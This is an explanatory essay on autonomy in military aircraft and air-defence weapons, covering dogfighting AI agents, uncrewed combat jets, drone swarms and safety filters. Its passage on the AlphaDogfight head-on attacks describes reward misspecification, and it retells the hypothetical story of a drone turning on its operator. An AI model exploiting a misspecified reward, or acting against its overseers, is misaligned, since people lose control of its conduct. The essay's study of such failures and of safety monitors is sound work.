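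Engineers have tried all three methods in air combat, which makes it useful for comparing them. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) trace the research back to the 1950s. They add that the flight software in service when they wrote, such as autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems, still relied on fixed rules, which they attribute to a general lack of trust in AI.

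### Written rules

With written rules, people specify both the situations and the response to each. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes several rule-based opponents that the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University built for a contest of simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). Under one rule, if the enemy was distant and at a small relative angle, the aircraft flew straight at it at full speed. A more advanced opponent used a state machine, a program that switches between a few named strategies when set conditions hold. If an enemy closed in from behind, for example, the program could slow the aircraft sharply so that the enemy overshot.

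The machine works out only which rule applies and how to move the stick and throttle to follow it, so an engineer can trace any action back to a line of code. Checking every combination of conditions is harder, because 20 yes-or-no conditions have 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million. Some will be situations the programmers never considered. An enemy who has worked out the braking rule can also trigger it on purpose.

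### Planning by search

A planner needs a goal instead of a list of responses. People give it a model of how the world reacts to each action, a formula that scores how bad a result is, and limits that no plan may break. The software tries out sequences of actions in the model, adds up the scores for each sequence and selects the one with the lowest total. It usually carries out only the first action, takes a new measurement and plans again, because its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

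Suppose an aircraft can take a direct route of 10 minutes, 3 of them within range of an enemy radar, or a detour of 14 minutes that avoids the radar completely. The engineers set this cost:

cost = minutes of flight + w × minutes within radar range

With w = 1, the direct route scores 13 and the detour 14, so the planner selects the direct route, which has the lower score. With w = 2, the scores are 16 and 14, so it selects the detour. No person chose the route, but whoever set w decided how much extra flying to accept to avoid a minute of exposure.

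In a dogfight, the number of possible plans grows rapidly with each decision the planner looks ahead. If an aircraft has seven manoeuvres to choose from and the planner looks ten decisions ahead, there are 7¹⁰ sequences, or about 282 million. If the enemy has the same choices, there are about 80 million billion combinations. Engineers therefore make the planner look fewer decisions ahead or simplify the flight model. Pope and colleagues note that many of these methods give approximate answers so that they can finish in reasonable time.

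A planner can store the scores of the options it rejected, which helps an engineer explain an action afterwards. To predict an action, someone generally has to run the planner on the same state estimate. The best-scoring plan may also be a bad one if the model is wrong, for example if it predicts that the enemy will keep turning left and the enemy turns right.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, people specify the simulator, the available actions, the training opponents and a numerical reward. The training program works out the policy. At first the agent, as engineers call the learned pilot, acts almost at random. The program makes actions that led to a higher total reward more likely and the others less likely, over many thousands of fights. It is looking for the policy with the highest average value of

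R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the reward after the first step and r_T the reward after the last. The agent also has to keep trying unfamiliar actions, or it would settle on the first tactic that worked.

Dogfights are hard to learn this way because only hits earn a reward, and an untrained agent flying at random almost never scores one. *Reward shaping* adds smaller rewards for progress, such as pointing the nose closer to the enemy. *Curriculum learning* starts the agent on easier tasks and gradually makes them harder. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping tends to encourage behaviour the designers did not intend. APL trained its best agents with a curriculum and *self-play*, in which an agent fights earlier versions of itself.

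The finished policy is a neural network and contains no readable rule such as "brake when followed", so engineers learn what it does mainly by running it. Pope and colleagues describe the work of Lockheed Martin's team, which ran 300 simulated fights between the agent it later submitted and three opponents. The agent won 191, lost 57 and drew 52.

Such tests can miss rare failures. Flying below 1,000 feet counted as a loss in the simulation, and an early version of the agent lost 5 of its 300 fights that way, although its reward included a penalty for low flight. The submitted version lost none that way in 300 fights, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. The agent consisted of three learned policies and a fourth that switched between them. Although each of the three had learned to avoid the ground, a risky sequence of switches could still bring the aircraft too low,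 so the team gave the switching policy its own penalty for low flight.

Identical copies of the agent sometimes behaved differently on different types of processor. Given the same inputs, their outputs differed by about a millionth. The agent made 50 decisions per simulated second, and these differences sometimes built up enough to turn a win into a loss. The team suspected that the hardware's rounding was the cause and trained the policies on values with fewer decimal places.

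### The AlphaDogfight trials

APL hosted the AlphaDogfight trials, a contest that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2019 to August 2020. Eight teams entered agents, some rule-based and some learned, and each agent flew a simulated F-16 fighter armed with a gun. The three-day final began with fights against opponents supplied by APL. The teams then fought one another, and the best four went into a knockout round. Heron Systems, which was not a traditional defence contractor, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4.

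Heron's agent then won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, who flew with a virtual reality headset. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0. Both wins were clear, but five fights is a small sample. If the fights were independent, an agent with a true win rate of 55% would still win five in a row about one time in twenty.

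The simulation also gave each agent the exact position, speed and heading of both aircraft, so the agents did not have to estimate the state (x̂ = x). GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered one of the other agents, pointed out that fighter pilots do not typically train in virtual reality and that the result might have been different in a setting they knew. The trials are strong evidence that a learned policy could outfly a skilled pilot in this simulation, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a real fight with imperfect sensors.

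### Why the agents attacked head-on

Fighter pilots learn to get and stay behind an opponent, who then cannot shoot back. Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents and fired from the front. GTRI described this as difficult and not typical of fighter pilots, and the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) compared the contest to "playing chicken". US Air Force training rules restrict head-on gun attacks because the two aircraft can collide.

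The scoring helps to explain the tactic. The simulator fired no bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. With d as the distance in feet, the formula was:

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The damage depended on distance and aim, but not on which way the opponent was facing. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, cross the scoring zone in 1.4 seconds. An agent that aims perfectly throughout inflicts about 0.7 units of damage. Following 1,750 feet behind an opponent allows the same damage in the same time, but the agent must first get behind it. Both aircraft can score in a head-on pass, so the more accurate one wins, and an agent that has exact data and makes 50 corrections a second has a large advantage over a person.

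This is an example of reward misspecification, in which the reward people write differs from what they want and the learner maximises the written reward. The scoring that Pope and colleagues describe had no separate penalty for a collision, although real pilots care a great deal about avoiding collisions.

The effect of the reward is clearest in Lockheed Martin's agent. One of its policies earned rewards for getting behind the opponent. The other two earned rewards for aiming at the opponent, whatever direction it was facing, and learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Heron's agent competed under the same scoring, so it probably learned its tactic for a similar reason, but Lockheed Martin's reward doesn't prove how Heron trained its agent.

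It is debatable whether the head-on attacks were a mistake. They won the contest, and an air force might accept a higher risk of collision when no pilot is on board. But in that case it should make the choice deliberately, and adding a collision penalty means deciding how large it should be. Suppose a head-on attack wins 60% of fights and causes a collision in 2%, while an attack from behind wins 50% and never causes one. With a reward of 1 for a win and a penalty of c for a collision, the average rewards are:

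head-on = 0.60 − 0.02c

from behind = 0.50

The agent will prefer head-on attacks whenever the penalty c is below 5. A penalty of 4 may look severe to the engineer who writes it, but it would not change the tactic.

In a thought experiment that was widely shared in 2023 as a real simulation result, a US Air Force drone attacked its own operator because the operator kept it from earning points. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who had told the story at a conference, later said that it was hypothetical. The Air Force had run no such test, so the story is only an illustration of reward misspecification.

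### From simulation to a real F-16

DARPA next put learned agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can fly under the control of experimental software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 over California, in what the Pentagon called the first such fight between AI and a human in real aircraft (DefenseScoop, 2024). According to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and then nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is little more than a second apart if that was their closing speed.

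*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. This is evidence that a learned policy can fly close manoeuvres in a real aircraft under supervision, but the announcement gives no score, so it does not show whether the policy fights better than a pilot. The X-62A has also been used to test software that blocks unsafe commands.

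### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The X-62A was a research aircraft with people on board. The US Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A began flight tests in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that both companies won production contracts in June 2026. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

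Three tests in 2026 show how the work was divided between software and people.

| Test | What the software did | What a person kept | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFQ-44A, July | Carried out the firing sequence within limits set by a pilot | The decision to release the weapon | Inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile, fired at a digital target |
| YFQ-44A with an F-22, October | Turned broad orders into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks | The choice of orders | Simulated combat only |
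| YFQ-42A, November | Carried out operator commands | The decision to release the weapon, under the programme's rules | AIM-120, fired at a digital target |

The October flight is the clearest example of self-control. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the F-22's pilot gave the uncrewed jet high-level orders instead of steering it, and the uncrewed jet's software worked out how to fulfil them and flew the manoeuvres.

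In the July test, the aircraft released an inert missile at a target that existed only in software. The test could therefore check the release and the data link, but not whether the aircraft would have found and hit a real opponent. Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* that the November test also used a digital target. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* places the November test at the Navy's China Lake range and says both aircraft were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December, alongside existing Air Force aircraft.

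Rogoway (2026) notes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons* that other countries had already fired missiles from comparable aircraft. In late 2025, Turkey's Kızılelma shot down a target drone with a radar-guided missile, and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120.

The official account of the July test, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), contains two statements that seem to conflict. The Air Force says that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons", but a general says the test validated that they can execute the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both can be true if a person consents to the shot and software then performs the steps that lead to release, which would be in-the-loop control of firing with self-actuation after consent.

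The Air Force does not say in its account whether the "parameters" specify one target or only a type of target, which matters here as it did with the homing torpedo. It also does not say whether engineers wrote the aircraft's tactics as rules or developed them through training, so the AlphaDogfight results are a poor guide to how these jets will behave.

### Agreement without a central operator

A pilot can direct one uncrewed jet by giving it individual orders. Directing dozens this way is much harder, and every order depends on a working radio link. Engineers therefore look for ways for the jets to coordinate by sending messages to each other.

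The simplest method is the consensus rule, in which each machine repeatedly moves its own value towards the values of its neighbours, the machines it can communicate with. For machine i:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + ε × Σ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the machine's current value, such as its proposed flying height. The sum covers every neighbour j, and ε sets the size of the correction. Suppose three drones have to agree on a height. Drone A proposes 90 m, B 120 m and C 180 m. A and C are out of range of each other, but both can communicate with B. With ε = ⅓, the proposals change as follows.

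| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 120 | 180 |
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 160 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 150 |
| 3 | 117 | 130 | 143 |

All three approach 130 m, the average of the original proposals, although A and C never exchange a message and no drone collects all the values. People specify the rule and the quantity it applies to, and the drones calculate the number. Because the rule is simple, engineers can prove when it will work.

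Large corrections make the group unstable, as with the vehicle that overcorrected its heading. With ε = 1, B's proposal goes from 120 to 150, then 90, then 210, and the swings keep growing. Lost links can split the group. If B and C cannot communicate from the start, A and B settle on 105 m while C stays at 180 m. The rule also assumes that no drone is faulty or compromised, since one that keeps sending a wrong value can pull the others towards it.

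### Dividing a search by auction

When the machines need to do different things, rather than just agree on a common height, engineers often use an auction in which each machine bids for tasks according to how well placed it is. Suppose three drones have to search three areas, and each drone calculates its flight time to each area in minutes.

| Drone | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 14 |
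| B | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 5 |

In the simplest auction, the shortest flight time wins. B takes the north with 3 minutes, C takes the south with 5, and A has to fly 9 minutes to the middle, for a total of 17 minutes. If A takes the north and B the middle, the total is 14 minutes, and every area has a drone after 5 minutes instead of 9.

In a better auction, each drone bids according to how much time it would lose by taking its next-best area. B would lose 2 minutes by searching the middle instead of the north, while A would lose 5 minutes by taking its next-best area. A can therefore outbid B for the north, and B moves to the middle. In software, each area has a price that rises as drones bid for it, and the bidding stops when every drone has an area and none would do better by switching at the current prices.

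The drones can run the auction without a central auctioneer. Each drone keeps a list of the best bids it has received, passes the list to its neighbours and gives up an area when a better bid arrives. In 2009 Choi, Brunet and How published a well-known method that combines auctions with consensus in this way. If B crashes, the others can auction the middle again. If the radio link fails, however, two drones may each list themselves as the winner of the same area, and another area may go unsearched.

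An auction is easier to check than a learned policy for a whole group because an engineer can inspect the bids and recalculate the result. People still decide what counts as a good bid. In this example, the bids include flight time but not remaining battery charge, so the auction could send a drone to an area it cannot return from.

### Swarms and mass launches

The word "swarm" is more useful when it means a group whose members change their actions in response to one another, though journalists and companies often use it for any large number of drones. A practical test is to remove one machine and see whether the others take over its work.

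Drone light shows fail that test. Operators in China have flown more than 10,000 drones from a single computer, but each drone follows a path that people prepared beforehand. In most mass attacks in the war in Ukraine, the drones also operate separately. Ukraine's air force counted 810 Russian attack drones and decoys on the night of 7 September 2025. Launching so many can overwhelm air defences even if each drone flies its own programmed route. People coordinated Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, in which President Volodymyr Zelensky said 117 drones were used with a corresponding number of operators.

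Drones have coordinated with one another in trials for about a decade. In October 2016 three US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, and the Pentagon reported that the drones made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation to one another. In 2022 researchers at Zhejiang University in China flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest with all the computing on board. The drones shared their planned paths and avoided the trees and one another. Neither test involved an enemy trying to disrupt the group.

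Larger trials have generally kept a person in charge of the group. Raytheon reported that one operator directed 130 real and 30 simulated drones in a DARPA urban exercise in 2021. The operator gave tasks to groups of drones instead of steering each one, much as the F-22 pilot gave tasks to a single jet in 2026.

Public evidence from combat is thinner. Israel reportedly used a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021 to find and help strike militants, but its military has released too little detail to show how much the drones coordinated by themselves. Ukraine's use of swarms is better documented. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones and at most eight, far fewer than in a Russian night raid. People set the target area, a reconnaissance drone worked out the route, and the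 bomber drones coordinated the timing of their strikes with one another.

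## How a combat system keeps itself within limits

When people set a target area for a group of drones, as Ukrainian forces have done, each drone still has to keep itself in the air and inside that area. Both are forms of self-regulation, which an aircraft carries out in layers. The innermost layer keeps the aircraft stable moment to moment. The layers around it detect faulty parts and adjust to damage, and the outermost layer blocks any command from a pilot or software that would take the aircraft past a limit.

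### Stability, faults and damage

Some aircraft cannot fly steadily without a computer. The F-16 is unstable by design, as NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, explains, so its computers constantly adjust the control surfaces, the movable parts of the wings and tail. In a simple example, let x be the error in the angle of the nose, in degrees, and let the error grow by a fifth in each cycle unless the controller applies a correction u:

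x′ = 1.2x + u

Without correction, an error of 1 degree grows to about 6 degrees in ten cycles. If the controller applies u = −0.5x̂ and the estimate x̂ is accurate, the error shrinks to about 0.03 degrees in the same time. A correction of −0.1x̂ would slow the growth but not stop it. Fixed formulas work well for this, and fighter aircraft have used them since the 1970s, so AI has little to add here.

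The corrections depend on accurate sensor readings, so aircraft commonly carry several copies of the important sensors. If three sensors report 5.0, 5.1 and 9.0 degrees, the software can use the middle value and mark the third sensor as faulty. This fails when two sensors share a fault, such as ice blocking both. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes two more checks. Each component can send a regular "heartbeat" signal, whose absence reveals a failure, and software can reject readings outside a reasonable range.

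Damage is harder to handle because it changes how the aircraft responds to a command. An adaptive controller compares the measured response with that expected of a healthy aircraft. If it commands a roll of 20 degrees per second and measures only 10, it can double its commands. That works until the control surfaces reach the end of their travel. If the aircraft is healthy but the sensor reads half the true value, the same correction doubles commands that were already correct.

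In the mid-2000s NASA tested an adaptive controller on a modified F-15. To imitate a jammed part, software froze one of the two stabilators, the horizontal tail surfaces that control pitch and help control roll. A neural network then adjusted the commands to the remaining surfaces. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network. NASA reported in 2007 that the network generally improved the response in pitch. In roll, however, the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make it rock from side to side. Pilots also adapt to a damaged aircraft, which is harder while software is changing how the aircraft responds.

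Other tests have involved much heavier damage. In 2008 the company Rockwell Collins reported that a small uncrewed version of the F/A-18 fighter had shed about 60% of one wing in flight, recovered and landed by itself. NASA's test is still more informative, because the agency compared flights with and without adaptation and published the poor result in roll as well as the good one in pitch.

### Supervising a controller that nobody has proved safe

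A stable aircraft with no faults will still fly into a hill if its pilot or software steers it there. Lockheed Martin's early dogfighting agent sometimes flew too low even though it was penalized for doing so in training. More training can make such failures rarer, but it doesn't prove that none remain.

Run-time assurance takes a different approach. It leaves the main controller as it is and adds a separate, simpler system that changes or replaces its commands when they would break a safety limit. It has four parts:

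- The *primary controller* flies the aircraft and pursues the mission. It can be a neural network or a human pilot. Engineers call it untrusted because nobody has proved it safe, not because they expect it to misbehave.
- The *monitor* checks whether the aircraft is about to break a limit.
- The *backup controller* has one or more simple actions ready, such as climbing or turning away.
- The *decision rule* determines which command reaches the actuators.

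The simplest rule is a switch:

u = the primary command, if the backup could still recover afterwards

u = the backup command, otherwise

The software predicts where the primary command would take the aircraft in the next step, then simulates the backup action from there. If the simulated path stays within every limit and ends in a condition the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as a level circle, the software allows the primary command. Otherwise, it switches to the backup while recovery is still possible.

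The simulation is necessary because a machine can be within its limits and already be certain to break them. A car that can brake at 4 m/s² and is 50 m from a wall can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2 × 4 × 50) = 20 m/s. At 25 m/s it needs 78 m to stop, but a monitor that checked only the car's position would not detect the problem until the crash.

The rule must also set when the primary controller regains control. In an *unlatched* system, this happens as soon as the danger has passed, which can make the machine switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers and wear out its actuators. A *latched* system keeps the backup in charge until a set condition holds, such as a clear path ahead. A third option is to blend the two controllers' commands gradually.

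Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the rule, and can retrain the primary controller without repeating that work. This is very useful for learned policies. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the primary controller, and that the safety guarantee no longer holds when the real aircraft differs significantly from the model.

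Limits can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and cross a *geofence*, a map boundary that the software must keep it within, at the same time. If separate monitors enforce the two limits, a common solution is to deal with the more urgent danger first, so the aircraft may avoid the ground but cross the geofence. That may be acceptable on a test range but may not be for an armed aircraft near a border. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it is more expensive and takes longer to develop.

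### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-documented example in military service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. The pilot is the primary controller. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the software locates the aircraft with satellite positioning and inertial sensors, builds a profile of the highest ground ahead from stored terrain data, and constantly recalculates a recovery path. If that path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

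Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. At about the third call, the system took over and levelled the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Because the unconscious pilot could not have done this himself, the case is unusually strong evidence that the system prevented a crash.

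The developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions only third. They feared that pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them needlessly, and one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The engineers used the results to define an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could work. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety buffer for low flying or turn the system off.

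Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's fighters. If those recoveries were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives an earlier count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020.

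The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The list of saves cannot confirm that figure because it omits any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The potential benefit is still large, because such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, as Weber (2024) also notes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

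Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions. The laboratory has developed a combined system that does, but it said in its earlier release that the aircraft still lacked a suitable data link to exchange positions. Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment. Older F-16s had analogue flight computers with no software to update, which is why Taiwan's upgraded F-16s still lacked Auto GCAS when one crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former Taiwanese F-16 instructor cautioned in NOWnews against blaming the crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

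More air forces are nevertheless adopting Auto GCAS. The F-35 has had it since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in 2026 that the US Navy would begin fitting it to two more types of jet, and in December Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026), an Israeli news report, said that Lockheed Martin would supply it for Israel's F-16s. The mechanism needs a map, a prediction and one well-tested manoeuvre, and does not require a learned model, although NOWnews describes the system as using AI.

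### Control barrier functions

Auto GCAS does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely, whereas a control barrier function restricts commands gradually as the machine approaches a limit. It starts with a function h(x) (unrelated to the h for human consent in the earlier table), which measures the margin between the current state and the limit. The margin is positive inside the limit, zero at it and negative beyond it. For a minimum altitude, h(x) is the aircraft's height above it. For a geofence, h(x) can be the distance to the boundary.

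The safety rule restricts how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h(x) ≥ −α × h(x)

With α = 0.1 per second, an aircraft 500 m above the floor may descend at up to 0.1 × 500 = 50 m/s. At 100 m it may descend at up to 10 m/s, and at 10 m at up to 1 m/s. An aircraft that started at 500 m and always descended at the maximum allowed rate would be 184 m above the floor after 10 seconds and 25 m above it after 30 seconds, and would never reach it.

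A *safety filter* applies this rule to the primary controller's commands. It selects the permitted command closest to the original, as *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) explains. If the controller keeps commanding a descent of 30 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the margin falls to 300 m, then reduces the descent rate as the margin shrinks further.

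A larger α gives the controller more freedom but requires harder manoeuvres later. With α = 0.5, the aircraft may still be descending at 50 m/s when it is 100 m above the floor. To keep obeying the rule, it must slow its descent by α × 50 = 25 m/s every second, about 2.5 times the acceleration of gravity. At the same speed with α = 0.1, it would need only 5 m/s every second. An aircraft that cannot pull up that hard will go below the floor even though it obeyed the rule until then.

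The altitude example leaves this problem out by assuming the controller can set the rate of descent directly. A real aircraft has to pitch to change its rate of descent and roll before it can turn, so a useful margin must also account for the aircraft's speed and direction. Molnar and colleagues built such margins and used them to make a simulated aircraft avoid another aircraft and two geofence boundaries at once. They note that capping commands at the aircraft's physical limits loses the formal guarantee, so they instead tuned the controllers to keep the commands reasonable in simulation.

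### Safety-filter tests on the X-62A

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that had flown under AI control in 2023, later served to test a safety filter in real flight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter called Guardrails, based on the theory of control barrier functions. It does not apply the α × h(x) rule directly. It simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest margin along the way. The smaller that margin, the more weight the backup gets:

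command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the last point where the backup can still keep the aircraft safe. For example, if the pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees per second towards a geofence and the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it, λ = 0.5 gives a roll of 5 degrees per second towards the fence and λ = 0.9 gives 7 degrees per second away from it.

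The team ran 14 test points on five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024, though the article also describes this as a week of flight testing. A human pilot flew the aircraft in every test and tried to break the limits.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
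| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling and descend through the floor | Both limits held, but the aircraft bobbed up and down near them |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and did not cross it |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load together | Tried repeatedly to break them for 10 minutes | The fence and the floor held, with slight excesses in load |

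The article counts all 14 test points as successes. The excess loads were small, but they show that a guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. The filter capped only the load it commanded, and the load on the aircraft could exceed that cap because the real actuators behaved in a more complicated way than the simple model assumed. The bobbing occurred because, near a limit, control shifted rapidly between the pilot pushing towards it and the backup pushing away. The team could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less influence, but it chose to preserve the pilot's control.

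Fourteen successes are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 20%, if each test is treated as an independent trial. The tests were also planned and flown high enough to leave plenty of room for recovery. Singletary is also chief executive of a company that develops this kind of safety software. Still, a determined pilot in a fighter is a much harder test than a simulation, and the team believes no one had previously flown a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-scale aircraft of this type.

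The article presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both AI and pilots. In theory, the filter does not depend on where a command comes from, but these flights tested it only with a human pilot. A learned policy can change its commands many times a second in patterns a pilot would never produce, which might make the bobbing worse or expose an error in the aircraft model.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical test flight in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. A filter would prevent collisions and geofence crossings, a second monitor would shut off the experimental software if the aircraft left a restricted range of flight conditions, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time. The plan includes these backups to the filter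 even though the flight would take place in daylight and good weather, with hardly any other traffic.

### Limits without a measurable margin

A safety filter needs a quantity that the machine can estimate, a limit on that quantity and an action that moves the machine away from the limit. Altitude, load and distance to a boundary meet these conditions. A drone that is too low can climb, for example. Civilian status does not meet them, because no action by the drone can change it and a camera may not show it. A farmer carrying a rifle and a fighter out of uniform may look the same on camera, and the difference between them lies in what they are doing and why. A detector can give the label "civilian" a score of 0.7, but the score describes an image rather than a distance from a limit, and the detector may be wrong even when the score is high.

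The law of war's proportionality rule raises another difficulty. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Engineers could write a margin for part of this rule, such as a maximum number of expected civilian deaths minus the current estimate. However, one death may be excessive for destroying a supply truck but not for stopping a missile launch. With a fixed maximum, the system would enforce a judgement that someone made earlier, perhaps without knowing what the weapon would encounter.

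Supporters of run-time assurance can reply that a weapon does not need to recognise every civilian if limits on area, time and target type keep it away from most of them. Suppose 0.2 civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre per hour, and a detector wrongly identifies 2% of them as targets. A weapon that searches 100 km² for 10 hours would encounter about 200 civilian vehicles and misidentify 4. If a geofence and a timer restrict it to 4 km² for half an hour, it would encounter 0.4 on average and misidentify 0.008, or about one vehicle every 125 missions.

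This large reduction requires no improvement in the detector. It is most convincing at sea or in empty country, where people can check the area beforehand and little is likely to change in half an hour. In a town, the same 4 km² could contain a hundred times as much traffic, which would raise the expected number of misidentified vehicles to 0.8 per mission.

The three limits also differ in how reliably software can enforce them. A timer is very reliable. A geofence is only as accurate as the weapon's position estimate, so jamming or inertial drift can leave the weapon outside the boundary while its computer calculates that it is inside. A limit on target type depends on the detector, so it offers no independent protection against the detector's mistakes. A family that drives into the area after the operator has checked it faces the same 2% risk of misidentification as it would without a fence.

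## Defensive weapons that fire automatically

Weapons that shoot down incoming missiles have operated for decades within limits on area, time and target type. Many can fire without a human command for each shot, and armed forces have accepted self-actuation more readily in these weapons than in almost any others. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries. It traces them to the Mark 56, an American system from the Second World War. Radars and computers have improved since then, but the survey concludes that the operating principle is the same.

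### How Phalanx works

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that ships use against missiles that have got past their other defences. American engineers developed it after anti-ship missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967, and it first went to sea on an aircraft carrier in 1980. The U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021) lists its functions as search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and "kill assessment" (checking whether the fire has destroyed the target).

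The radar searches the sky around the ship and detects objects by their echoes. According to SIPRI, software then checks whether each object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. Phalanx engages only objects that are heading for the ship at a speed between two preset limits, which the crew can change.

The path test uses simple geometry. Suppose an object 5 km east of a large ship flies west at 300 m/s and drifts north at 3 m/s. It will arrive in about 17 seconds, having drifted only 50 m, so it may well hit the ship. If it drifts north at 60 m/s instead, it will pass about 1 km away.

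None of these tests establishes what the object is or who owns it. Larger air defence systems often include an identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which sends a coded radio query to an approaching aircraft. IFF is uncommon on close-in guns, and it can positively identify only friendly aircraft. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken radio. Crews therefore give air defence systems the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which the systems use to determine where it is safe to fire.

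Once an object passes the tests, the radar tracks it and the computer calculates where to aim. If a bullet takes one second to arrive, a missile travelling at 300 m/s moves 300 m in that time, so the gun has to fire at the missile's future position. The radar also tracks the outgoing bullets, measures how far they miss and corrects the aim. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds.

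The software then estimates whether it has destroyed the target. An older U.S. Department of Defense page, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, also lists "cease fire" among the functions Phalanx performs automatically. If the gun stops too early, a damaged missile may still hit the ship, but shooting at wreckage uses up ammunition and time that the gun may need for the next missile.

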